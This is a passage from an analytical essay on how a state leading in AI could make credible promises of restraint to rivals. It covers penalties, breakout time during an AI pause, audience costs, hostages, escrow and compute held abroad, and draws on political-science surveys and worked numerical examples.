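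These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that a state is either wholly restrained or wholly aggressive and that its rival is certain the advantage is coming. They still show that a penalty has to match the value of domination to the most aggressive government that might hold power when the advantage arrives. That value is likely to grow with the advantage.

### When intentions change

A government may mean to keep a promise and then lose office. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models of costly signals treat a state's aims as fixed, although new people come to power and people's aims change. Rivals may expect a state to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of restraint in ordinary politics is a poor guide to how anyone would use it.

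To show the effect, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state may turn aggressive before its advantage arrives. A rival that waits can expect to lose V_B multiplied by the chance of this change, while a rival that fights loses c. It will stay at peace only if

chance of a change ≤ c/V_B

If domination would be five times as bad for the rival as war, the rival will tolerate at most a one-in-five chance of it. The more destructive a war would be, the more risk the rival will accept, which again favours peace between nuclear powers. But small risks add up. If a state had a 2 per cent chance each year of turning permanently aggressive, the chance that it had done so would pass 20 per cent in the twelfth year.

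This limit matters only when the penalty, m, is smaller than the changed government's gain from domination, V_D. Otherwise, even an aggressive government will hold back, and the rival need not care whether a restrained government has become aggressive. The rival has to judge how likely it is that some later government will value domination more than avoiding the penalty.

Suppose a later government's gain from breaking its word is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10. A penalty of 8 leaves a one in five chance that the gain will be larger, so a rival that accepts a risk of up to one in five will stay at peace. If greater power doubles the range to between 0 and 20, the same penalty leaves a three in five chance that the government will break its word, and the penalty would have to rise to 16 to bring the risk back to one in five. A penalty therefore has to be large enough to allow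 for both changes of government and growth in what those governments could gain.

### How growing power brings a capability back

If a state has removed the capability, a new government with different aims cannot act on them until it has rebuilt what its predecessor gave up. That delay protects the rival fully, whoever is in office, as long as

rebuild time > time to detect the work + time to respond

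A commitment can meet this condition when a state makes it and fail it later. In an earlier example, a state needed 18 months to rebuild, while its rivals needed 6 months to notice and 9 to respond. If better tools cut the rebuild time by a tenth every year, it would be 16.2 months after one year and 14.6 after two, which is less than the 15 months the rivals need, although the state had broken no rule.

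Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how this might happen in AI. In the model, two countries agree to stop making their AI systems more capable. Their compute, the chips and data centres they use for AI, keeps doubling every six months. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Gan assumes that research capacity doubles only once a year. A country that secretly resumes work late in the pause therefore progresses faster than one that cheats at the beginning.

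In Gan's main example, the second-place country is six months behind when the pause begins. If it started working in secret immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. It would need 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspections that took ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

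For a leading state that wants to reassure others, the more relevant question is how quickly it could build a decisive lead if it broke the agreement itself. Gan measures this by the progress that a full-speed programme would have made in its first 6, 12 or 18 months, and calculates how long a secret programme would take to make the same progress later in the pause. For 12 months' worth of progress, the time needed d months into the pause is

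12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

which gives 12 months when d is 0 and 7 months when d is 12. The table shows the results for all three amounts of progress.

| Progress that would give a decisive lead | Time needed at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months' worth | 6 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 months' worth | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
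| 18 months' worth | 18 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months |

A state that stops close to a decisive lead gives its rivals much less warning than one that stops further away. A state that wants to be believed therefore benefits from committing itself early or giving up more than it needs to.

The ability to break out grows while the countries' AI systems stay exactly as capable as they were, so rivals could not easily see the change. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in power that Powell studied.

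Warning time also affects how well penalties work. In Gan's example, cheating stops being attractive if the chance of discovery in time is 32 per cent, because the other country would then resume the race and cancel the cheater's head start. As warning time shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same chance of discovery. The countries share the cost of inspections, which becomes more than they will pay 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. If the leading country can also break out faster as its compute grows, and needs 12 months' worth of progress for a decisive lead, the cost reaches that point after 12.4 months.

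Gan chose the values behind these figures to illustrate the model, not as forecasts. A 32 per cent chance of discovery may be enough to deter governments that weigh their gains and losses as the model assumes. It would be poor protection against a reckless government, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A rival that fears for its survival would probably want much more frequent inspections.

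Rebuild times in AI may also be short in practice. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

In Gan's model, cooperation eventually stops being workable because the pause allows compute to grow. If both countries froze their compute as well, a secret programme would take as long in the second year as in the first. Cooperation remains workable for 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, but only 10.9 months if it doubles every three. A capability-removing commitment therefore lasts longer if it also limits whatever would make rebuilding faster, although in AI that could mean limiting the growth of much of the industry.

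Removal can also weaken because rivals become unable to respond. A state that scraps one weapon but keeps growing richer and more advanced in other ways may become too strong for its rivals to answer, however early they notice that it is rebuilding. In the worked example, the limit would then no longer keep the weaker state's chance of winning at one in three. But the state can do something about both problems by widening the limit. To keep its penalties effective, it would have to make sure that other countries stayed strong enough to impose them, which again means limiting its own lead.

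### When penalties are still enough

Penalties have the advantage that a state can accept them without giving anything up, and in some circumstances they are strong enough. The most important is doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Nuclear retaliation is itself a penalty, and its force depends on the attacker's chance of avoiding it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

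V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers in either case. Ignoring I, a state with an even chance of success would need a prize worth as much as D to justify a strike. With a 90 per cent chance, the prize would need to be worth only a ninth of D, and with a 99 per cent chance, about a hundredth.

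Retaliation thus loses most of its force as a penalty only when a state is very confident that it can disarm its rival. The paper assumes that a country with AGI would face no threat of retaliation because it would dominate its rivals completely. That assumption is doubtful because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), highly advanced AI might give no decisive advantage over a country whose systems were only slightly behind.

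A rival can also doubt several things at once. Suppose it saw an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would then get one, and an even chance that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The chance of all three would be one in eight, which is below the one in five that a rival would accept if domination were five times as bad as war. A penalty would then be an extra reassurance, and it might be enough even if it could not restrain the most aggressive government imaginable. But these doubts may not last, because an AI programme that suddenly sped up could make a rival think all three more likely at once.

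A short lead also helps, because it leaves less time to gain from breaking a promise. In the worked example, the rising state gains 0.7 by breaking its promise when q is 0.1. If its lead lasted only a tenth of the later period, the gain would be about 0.07, and other countries could punish it once they had caught up. A lasting loss of trade worth 0.1 would then be enough to deter it.

The argument fails if the state can use a brief lead to make itself permanently dominant. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because rapid AI progress could take systems from roughly human-level to far superior in that time. A rival that agreed with him would not be much reassured by expecting to catch up within a year. It would want to know what the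 leading state could do in that year, and how quickly anyone could stop it.

Finally, a penalty can remain effective if it grows with the leading state's economy. Patell and Guest note that a sum that is very large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. If the state's economy grew tenfold, a fixed penalty worth 5 per cent of a year's output would fall to half a per cent. A penalty that rose with output, such as the loss of a growing deposit held in another country, would still be worth 5 per cent. It would restrain the state only if it exceeded what the state could gain by breaking its word and the state could not use its new power to take the deposit back.

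## Reputation and audience costs

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy publicly pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba, which helped to settle the crisis. The United States kept the forces it would have needed for an invasion, so the promise depended on what its leaders expected to lose by breaking it. For example, voters might have turned against a president who broke his word, and foreign governments might have stopped believing American promises.

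Audience costs are what a leader loses, at home or abroad, for publicly breaking a commitment. Many political scientists use the term only for losses at home and call those abroad reputation costs. Both are tied-hands costs, because the leader incurs them only after breaking the commitment. Nobody knows the size of an audience cost until the audience reacts, whereas the house buyer in Schelling's example knew that he would forfeit exactly $5,000.

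### How a public promise is supposed to bind

Fearon set out the theory in a 1994 article about threats. A democratic leader who threatens to fight and then backs down will lose support at home. An opponent who knows this has reason to take the threat seriously, so democracies should tend to get their way in crises. The same reasoning can apply to a promise of restraint, in five steps:

1. A leader makes a promise in public, clearly enough for people to tell whether the leader has kept it.
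2. If the leader breaks it, people notice and agree that it was a breach.
3. Voters, foreign governments or both punish the leader.
4. The leader expects this punishment and minds it enough to keep the promise.
5. The rival understands all this in advance and believes the promise.

The penalty has to satisfy the earlier condition pL > G, but p is now the chance that people notice the breach, agree that it was one, and punish it. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance of punishment is only about 34 per cent. In the worked example, where the rising state could gain 0.7 by breaking its promise, the loss would then have to exceed about 2, or two-thirds of everything the states will divide later.

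### Whether voters punish a broken promise

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. It used experiments in public opinion surveys, asking people to judge leaders who had made foreign threats and then backed down. Respondents disapproved of backing down under a wide range of conditions, and disapproved more strongly the further the leader had escalated.

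Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the approval a leader loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. If backing down would lower a leader's approval by 10 points and an unpopular war would lower it by 20, the leader still has reason to back down. Trager and Vavreck ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A leader who has promised restraint faces a similar comparison. Voters might dislike a broken promise, but they might dislike a missed chance to end a threat to their country even more.

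Only a few experiments have tested promises of peace, and their results conflict. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) reviews them. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who joined a conflict after promising to stay out of it, and Quek (2017) reported a similar result. But when Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues, they did not find the effect. They suggested that it may depend on time and context, which would make it a weak basis for a promise that has to last for decades.

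### Whether the other side believes in the punishment

The prospect of voters punishing a leader reassures a rival only if the rival expects it to happen. Quek measured how large a cost must be to affect what people believe. In December 2017, 1,707 Americans read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. They were told how costly the signal was to X (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly), and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. Each person saw only one kind of cost at one level. The table gives the average ratings.

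| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small tied-hands cost did not make the threat more credible, and even the largest added less than half a point. Only reducible costs helped when they were small. Fearon had suggested that small costs might fail because a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. If promises work like threats, a promise that a leader could break with only slight embarrassment may be no more credible than one the leader could break without consequence.

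Politicians decide whether to start a preventive war, and their judgements may differ from the public's. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Signals that tied hands or sank costs made both the politicians and the Israeli public more likely to think that a state would fight. But the politicians differed a great deal in how much they believed the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience. A promise that convinces one government might therefore not convince its successor.

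Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked whether people in a threatened country realise that the foreign leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. Their 1,404 American respondents did, and expected a dictator to suffer about as much as a democratic leader. Chinese leaders might therefore be able to bind themselves in this way as well as American leaders can. But the experiment cannot show how the leaders of an authoritarian state would see an American president's promise.

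### What happened in real crises

Historians of actual crises have found much less evidence. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves completely and nearly always keep room to change course.
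- The public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether a leader's words and deeds match.
- People care about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian leaders who receive a democracy's threats do not see audience costs as the theory assumes.

Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a minor part in a few crises where the public had wanted a hard line from the start. Even in those crises, it is hard to tell whether voters objected to the leader's inconsistency or weakness.

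The political scientist Kenneth Schultz had already pointed out that the most effective audience costs would not appear in the historical record, because leaders who expect heavy punishment for bluffing will avoid it. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. Surveys avoid the problem Schultz identified because the researcher decides which leaders bluff, but the opinions they record are about an imaginary crisis. The two kinds of evidence suggest that audience costs exist but are usually too small to decide what a leader does.

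If voters mostly judge results, a leader who breaks a promise of restraint and wins has little to fear from them. Snyder and Borghard describe leaders who excused abandoned threats by claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, or that some minor measure had carried out the threat. A leader who attacked a rival's AI programme after promising restraint could make similar excuses, saying that the attack was defensive or that the promise had never covered cyber operations.

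Reiter's argument that governments avoid binding themselves also conflicts with a common account of the Cold War. Schelling and others thought the United States made its alliances believable by staking its reputation on defending each ally, since failing to defend one might make the others doubt its word. Reiter argues that American leaders left themselves ways out of those promises.

States also seem reluctant to spend money only to signal resolve. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, collected the examples scholars usually give and found almost no clear cases. States prefer to spend money on improving their chances in a war or on paying some of its costs in advance. Such spending can make a threat more believable, but it is a poor way to reassure a rival, who now faces a better-prepared opponent.

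### How an opponent can untie a leader's hands

The size of an audience cost also depends on what the other side does after the commitment. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, identifies three ways an opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down: a counterthreat, reassurance, and an appeal to shared norms. In his experiments, these reduced both the public cost of backing down and the perceived damage to reputation. Snyder and Borghard also describe opponents helping a leader save face, for example by letting the leader present a setback as minor.

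An opponent has good reason to help a leader back out of a threat, but not out of a promise of restraint. It might still do so by accident. A rival that issued threats or sped up its own weapons programmes would give the leading state's government an explanation for breaking its promise that voters might accept. Quek tested commitments to stand firm, so researchers would need to test this extension of his result separately.

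### What foreign governments do about a broken assurance

Foreign governments can respond to a broken promise even when voters do not care. In their survey of Americans about a crisis with China, Cebul and colleagues also varied China's past conduct. Respondents read that China and Vietnam had settled a dispute over the Paracel Islands in 2020 by dividing them. Some then read that China had kept to the deal for five years, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

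According to Takei, a bad record lowered respondents' confidence in China's assurance to the United States by about 0.30 on a five-point scale, while being the stronger side lowered it by 0.18. The effect of the record did not differ significantly between a strong China and a weaker one. But respondents who read about the bad record learned both that China had broken a deal and that it had behaved aggressively, so their distrust might have come from either.

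In May 2024, Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults to separate the reaction to a broken promise from the reaction to a military build-up itself. Respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive build-up in the 2030s, and half also read that it could count as a departure from that country's earlier commitment to peace. Because everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the two halves came from the broken promise.

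| Country building up its forces | Fall in confidence in its future promises (scale of 1 to 4) | Fall in the share of people likely to believe them |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 | 5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

The respondents judged China, their country's rival, more harshly than Japan, its ally. If governments react the same way, a leading state's allies would be slow to condemn it for breaking a promise to a rival. Yet those allies would be best placed to punish it, because they trade with it, host its forces and supply its industries.

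A loss of confidence is also a mild punishment unless it has other consequences. In addition, Takei asked whether respondents supported the policy change, wanted to work with the country's government, and trusted its government and citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and respondents still wanted to cooperate on matters of shared concern, even though they were less willing to believe the country's next promise.

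### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why a method that works for threats may fail for promises. Growing power helps a state's threats but harms its assurances, and it also frees the state from the pressures that make it behave well. The state's good conduct while it is weak may therefore be poor evidence of what it will do later, and a state with hostile aims has a strong reason to behave well until it has gained power.

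An honest state also gives up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. If it intends to fight, it loses nothing by making a public threat, because it never expects to back down. To prove that it is peaceful, it usually has to do something that leaves it less secure, such as cutting its forces. Some peaceful states will refuse to take that risk, which makes it harder for rivals to tell them apart from aggressive states, since those can copy the small gestures that peaceful states are willing to make.

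Rivals may also misjudge what a friendly gesture shows. If a leading state shared its best medical AI with a rival, the rival could see this as general goodwill or as a concession on something the leading state cares little about. A state that is bargaining has reason to be open about its priorities, because it wants concessions on what it values most, but a state that wants to seem harmless would rather have its rival treat every friendly act as important and every hostile one as trivial.

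Yoder adds that a state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival would otherwise take damaging steps against it. A leading state has this reason while its rival can still attack or arm itself effectively, but may lose it once its lead is secure, which is about when it could first break its promise safely.

### When the punishers are missing

A decisive advantage would weaken every source of punishment for breaking a commitment. Voters in the leading state would share in the gains from domination, including the safety of no longer facing a hostile nuclear power. They might approve of the breach, and a government could delay their judgment by acting in secret. Some would object on moral grounds, perhaps in large numbers, but experiments on small conflicts cannot show how many.

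According to research that Takei reviews, states without a reputation for peace are more likely to face aggression and have more trouble forming alliances. These consequences are serious for an ordinary state, but they would matter little to a country that nobody could successfully attack.

Reputation normally gives a state a reason to keep its promises, because a state that cheats loses future agreements. That reason disappears if breaking a promise would let the state impose its terms without any agreement, since it would no longer need others to trust it.

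### Why a dominant state might still want to be trusted

Against this, Cebul and colleagues argue that strong states need a reputation for restraint more than weak ones do. A strong state usually wants others to comply without a fight, and they will not comply if they expect punishment or new demands anyway. Before the Iraq war of 2003, Saddam Hussein had little reason to accept American demands if he thought the United States would seek to overthrow him whatever he did. They also cite research finding that the American advance into North Korea in October 1950 convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive aims and led him to dismiss its later promises of restraint. In both cases the United States was far stronger than its opponent, and distrust helped bring on a war it had to fight.

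Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, is an example of successful restraint. After Germany's victories over Austria and France, he took no Austrian territory and committed Germany to a series of treaties, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. His successors then undermined the policy. A reputation can belong to a leader as well as to a country, and it fades as past conduct becomes less informative, so a rival cannot be sure that it will keep benefiting.

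A good record can reassure a rival who is unsure of a state's aims by showing that they are limited. It can also be valuable enough that the state will not risk losing it. Cebul and colleagues accept that information about a state's aims does not solve a commitment problem. Only a reputation that is valuable enough can do that.

The argument is strongest for a state that is far ahead but would still lose many lives and much money by using force, as the United States did in Korea and Iraq. Such a state has many agreements left to make, and it can get better terms in each if others believe its promises. The argument is much weaker for a state that could easily disarm its rivals, because it would no longer need their consent.

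### An AI company that changed its pledge

The AI company Anthropic has already revised a public promise of restraint. The comparison to a state is limited, because Anthropic has no army and its pledge was about its own development of AI systems, in a market where its rivals sell similar products.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

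Anthropic said it changed the pledge because competitors were pressing ahead. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't imply that anyone at the company was insincere in 2023. The company also made the change openly. But the pledge was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it, so only the risk of losing trust held the company to it, and that risk did not outweigh the reasons for the change.

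Anthropic's promise gave way because its competitors were close, but a state's promise to its rivals is more likely to give way because they have fallen far behind. A country leading in AI could face both pressures in turn. While its lead was small, its leaders could say that restraint would let the rival overtake them, and once its lead was large, the rival would have little power to object.

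## Assets placed in other hands

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by sending their children to live at each other's courts. A ruler who broke his word put his child at risk, even if his subjects did not object. Social scientists now use "hostage" for any asset that a promiser places where someone else can seize or destroy it if the promise is broken. A leading state could offer money or equipment as a hostage, and the prospect of losing trade can also deter it from breaking its word.

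*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) models when a hostage is valuable enough to bind the person who posts it. One person must decide whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing that trust. The second person may first post a hostage, an asset he loses only if he abuses the trust. The hostage binds him if it is worth more to him than he would gain from the abuse. This is the earlier condition pL > G with p = 1, because the loss is certain to follow.

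### Why a buyer would give a hostage

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, by the economist Williamson (1985), explains why businesses give each other hostages, building on his 1983 article. His account concerns deals that courts cannot enforce cheaply or well, which makes it useful for states, since they have no effective court at all.

In his model, a supplier can make a product cheaply only by first buying equipment that has no other use. The buyer may later cancel the order because demand is weak, leaving the supplier with a loss. Suppose the equipment costs $10 per unit and making each unit then costs another $20. The buyer can resell the unit for anywhere from $0 to $100, with every price equally likely, but learns the price only after ordering.

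If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge about $35.50 to break even, and the buyer will cancel whenever the unit would resell for less than that. If the buyer instead agrees to forfeit $10 to the supplier when it cancels, the supplier can break even at $30. Because cancelling costs the buyer $10, it takes delivery whenever it can resell the unit for more than $20, which is what the unit costs to make. The buyer's average profit rises from $20.80 to $22.

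The buyer benefits from making it expensive to change its own mind, much as the rising state in the worked example would benefit if it could guarantee its rival a later share.

### What makes a good hostage

A holder who wants the asset may look for an excuse to keep it, so money is a flawed hostage in this example even though the $10 exactly covers the supplier's loss. Williamson's supplier could follow the letter of the contract while provoking the buyer into cancelling, or pretend to have bought equipment.

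His remedy is an asset that the giver values and the holder does not. He imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage. He says the king should send the "ugly" one, because losing her would hurt the king just as much and the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

Williamson recommends such a hostage when its purpose is to show that the giver is reliable. If the hostage must also compensate for a broken promise, the holder will want something of value to itself, as the supplier wants the $10. A state that feared for its survival would care much more about preventing a breach than about compensation, since a seized bank account would do little to make up for lost independence. The king's choice is therefore the better model for a leading state.

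An asset that the holder does not want poses another difficulty. If destroying the asset gains the holder nothing, the holder may decide not to do it, especially if the leader threatens to retaliate. A loss is more certain when nobody has to decide to impose it. Raub gives the example of a professional whose employer has spent a lot on training and equipping him and fears that he will leave. The professional buys a house near his job. If he then quits for an employer far away, he has to pay for another move and leave his friends behind, without his old employer having to do anything.

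### Trade that would stop

Most states already have something like this at stake, because a country that attacks or frightens its trading partners risks losing their trade. The harm would depend on how cheaply and quickly the country could make the goods itself.

Suppose a country imports goods for $100 billion a year that would cost $180 billion to make at home. Once it had built the factories, losing the imports would cost it $80 billion a year. If AI cut the cost of making them at home to $110 billion, the loss would be only $10 billion a year, even if its partners were still willing to impose the same embargo. AI might also help the country build the factories sooner, shortening the time it had to go without the goods.

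AI could also weaken the resolve of the leading state's partners. If their hospitals and companies had come to rely on the leader's AI services, an embargo might hurt them more than it hurt the leader.

Trade losses would still matter for goods that remained hard to replace. AI may be able to design a better chip, but someone still has to build a factory to make it. Electricity and land for data centres might also be hard to replace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institution, reports that developers in the United States face tightening limits on grid capacity, stricter permitting and political opposition, while Gulf states offer them energy and capital.

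A leader could also preserve the penalty by promising not to build its own substitutes, such as chip factories. Its partners would have to watch for new factories, and the promise would protect them only as long as an embargo would hurt the leader before it could finish building those factories.

### Putting a deposit in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for two or more others and releases them on agreed terms. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put money or other assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise of restraint. This would be one of Quek's reducible costs. Escrow has an advantage over reputation, because losing the assets would hurt the United States even if American voters approved of the breach and foreign governments had lost their influence.

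The parties would have to agree when to return the deposit. If the holder paid it back on a fixed schedule, an aggressive government could wait until too little was left to deter it. Suppose the deposit is worth 10, the holder returns 1 each year, and breaking the promise would be worth 6. After the fifth repayment only 5 remains, and the promise no longer binds.

Patell and Guest offer two solutions to this problem. The holder could keep the deposit for a long, fixed period after the United States reached an agreed level of AI development, giving US rivals time to catch up or negotiate a new international order. Alternatively, the deposit could be something the United States could keep using while it stayed in escrow permanently.

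The size of the deposit is a harder problem. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters, about 2 per cent of the country's annual output. Congress seems very unlikely to put that much money in foreign hands, yet a government that expected to dominate the world might consider losing it a small price.

A fixed sum would also matter less as the economy grew, so Patell and Guest suggest either raising the deposit over time or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country's founding documents would be good hostages by Williamson's rule, because they mean far more to that country than to anyone else. But a leader willing to threaten another nation's survival would probably be willing to lose them.

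Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. If so, a deposit would fail whenever the leader thought holding back would let a rival catch up and destroy it. But the objection is weaker when the leader feels safe and is only tempted by better terms. In the worked example, the rising state gains 0.7 by breaking its promise, so a certain loss of more than 0.7 would deter it.

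The leader might also take the deposit back by force, using the same weapons it used to attack its rival. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the attack. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking one. Dividing the deposit among several countries would help, because a raid on the first would warn the others. It would help less if the leader could surprise them all at once, as a state with a decisive advantage in cyber operations might.

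### Chips in a foreign country

Patell and Guest find compute the most promising asset for a permanent deposit, because the United States could keep using chips housed abroad and would lose them to the host country only if it broke its promise.

Williamson describes a similar arrangement in franchising, drawing on work by the economist Benjamin Klein. A brand's owner may require franchisees to rent their land from it on short leases. If a franchisee lets standards slip, the owner can end the lease, and the franchisee loses much of the money spent on the shop.

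Placing chips abroad can bind the United States both by changing its incentives and by removing capability. While it keeps its promise, it can use every chip, and only the threat of losing them restrains it. If the host cuts the connection or destroys the chips, the United States has less compute. That loss would hold back even a leader who had ignored the threat, until the United States replaced the chips.

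Chips are a poor hostage by Williamson's rule, however, because the host would want them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects AI computing capacity by region, lists plans for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. They total almost 24 gigawatts, more than it projects for Europe by 2031. A host that wanted the chips might claim that the United States had broken its word as an excuse to keep them. One safeguard would be to make chips that run only with a key that their owner holds. The host could then switch off or destroy the chips, but not use them.

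The choice of host matters too. Canada and South Korea are American allies, and Takei's survey suggests that allies are judged less harshly for breaking promises, so China might doubt that either would seize American chips to protect it. Beijing would find a close partner of China more convincing, but Americans would worry that the partner might seize the chips without good reason or steal the AI models running on them.

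### How much compute would have to be abroad

To see how large the deposit would have to be, suppose the leader has seven times as much compute as its rival. *Compute Power by Geography*, a summary of 482 computing clusters by the data website Visuals for Humans, gives roughly this ratio for the United States and China today, putting their shares of the world total at 77.6 and 10.8 per cent. The list is incomplete, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

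The example also assumes that:

- military strength depends on having more compute than the rival, and an attack would need it throughout;
- every chip is equally useful;
- the leader cannot recover or replace any of the lost chips at once.

The table shows what share of its compute the leader would need to have abroad for the loss of that share to cut its 7-to-1 lead to a smaller ratio. The share depends on whether the host destroys the chips or lets the rival use them.

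| Lead after the loss | Share abroad if the host destroys the chips | Share abroad if the rival can use them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 57% | 14% |
| 2 to 1 | 71% | 24% |
| 1 to 1 | 86% | 43% |

If the host destroyed the chips, the leader would need to have most of its compute abroad before the loss made much difference. A much smaller share would be enough if the rival could use the chips, because each chip lost would weaken the leader and strengthen the rival. But this would give the rival a strong reason to fake or provoke a breach, the danger that Williamson's rule is meant to avoid.

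Europe 2031 projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have only about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. Even if American companies owned all of it, it would make up about 13 per cent of their total, assuming the United States still housed about three-quarters of the world's compute. A deposit large enough to matter would therefore require a huge change in where companies build.

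The loss might also be brief. Suppose each country's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and the host destroys five-sevenths of the leader's chips. The lead falls from 7:1 to 2:1. But the leader's suppliers keep delivering new chips, and six months later the lead is back to 4.5:1. If 3:1 were enough for a decisive advantage, the leader would reach it again in about two months. Even if the host had destroyed all the leader's chips, the leader would reach 3:1 in less than five months.

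These figures assume that the leader already has data centres ready for the new chips and, more importantly, that it can keep buying chips. If foreign suppliers stopped selling to it when the host destroyed the leader's chips, the leader would stay at 2 units while its rival grew from 1 to 2, catching up in six months. Escrow would therefore work much better with a chip embargo than alone.

The threat is also weaker if the rising state can replace lost compute quickly. In the worked example, the state receives 2.2 if it keeps its promise and gains 0.7 by breaking it. If half of the 2.2 comes from its compute, permanently losing 64 per cent of that compute would cancel the gain. But if the state could replace the chips within a tenth of the later period, losing all of them would reduce its payoff by only about 0.11, and it would break its promise.

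The deposit would also have to grow quickly to keep the same share. According to *AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a deposit equal to today's largest data centre would, in two years, have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest one.

### Penalties that nobody has to impose

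A host country might lose its nerve, accept a bribe or give in to threats. Patell and Guest's third speculative idea, automatic degradation, would not rely on a host. If sensors or other evidence showed a first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. A state that did not trust any mechanism could instead leave its data centres open to attack and let its rivals impose the penalty.

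The designers would have to decide how long the penalty should last. A lock that opened after a year would do less harm than destroying the assets if the mechanism made a mistake, but it would also deter less. In Raub's simplest model, a person would put up a hostage of any value because he is sure of getting it back. Raub finds this implausible, and notes that real contracts make employees who leave early repay only part of their training costs. The risk of losing a deposit by mistake gives a state one reason to care how large it is.

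Both states would have reason to tamper with the evidence. The leader would want to hide a real attack from the sensors, and its rival might want to fake one, because it would gain a great deal from crippling the leader's AI. Patell and Guest think jamming a signal may often be easier than forging one that passes security checks, which would favour the leader. But with sensors that measure physical effects, such as radar echoes or ground tremors, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one completely.

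An invented example shows how these dangers make each other worse. Suppose the leader would gain 8 by breaking its promise. If it had a one in five chance of blocking the mechanism, the penalty would have to be at least 10 to deter it, because 0.8 × 10 = 8. If its growing power raised that chance to three in five, the penalty would have to be at least 20. Suppose the mechanism also has a 1 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 per cent, and each one would now impose twice the penalty on an innocent leader. An honest government would therefore have more reason to refuse the larger penalty that a stronger leader needs.

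A human check, like the Security Council vote in the Iran deal, would reduce the danger of false alarms. But Patell and Guest warn that a state with a decisive advantage might use any such override to escape the penalty, by controlling the vote instead of having to defeat the sensors. They leave open whether an override would be worth having.

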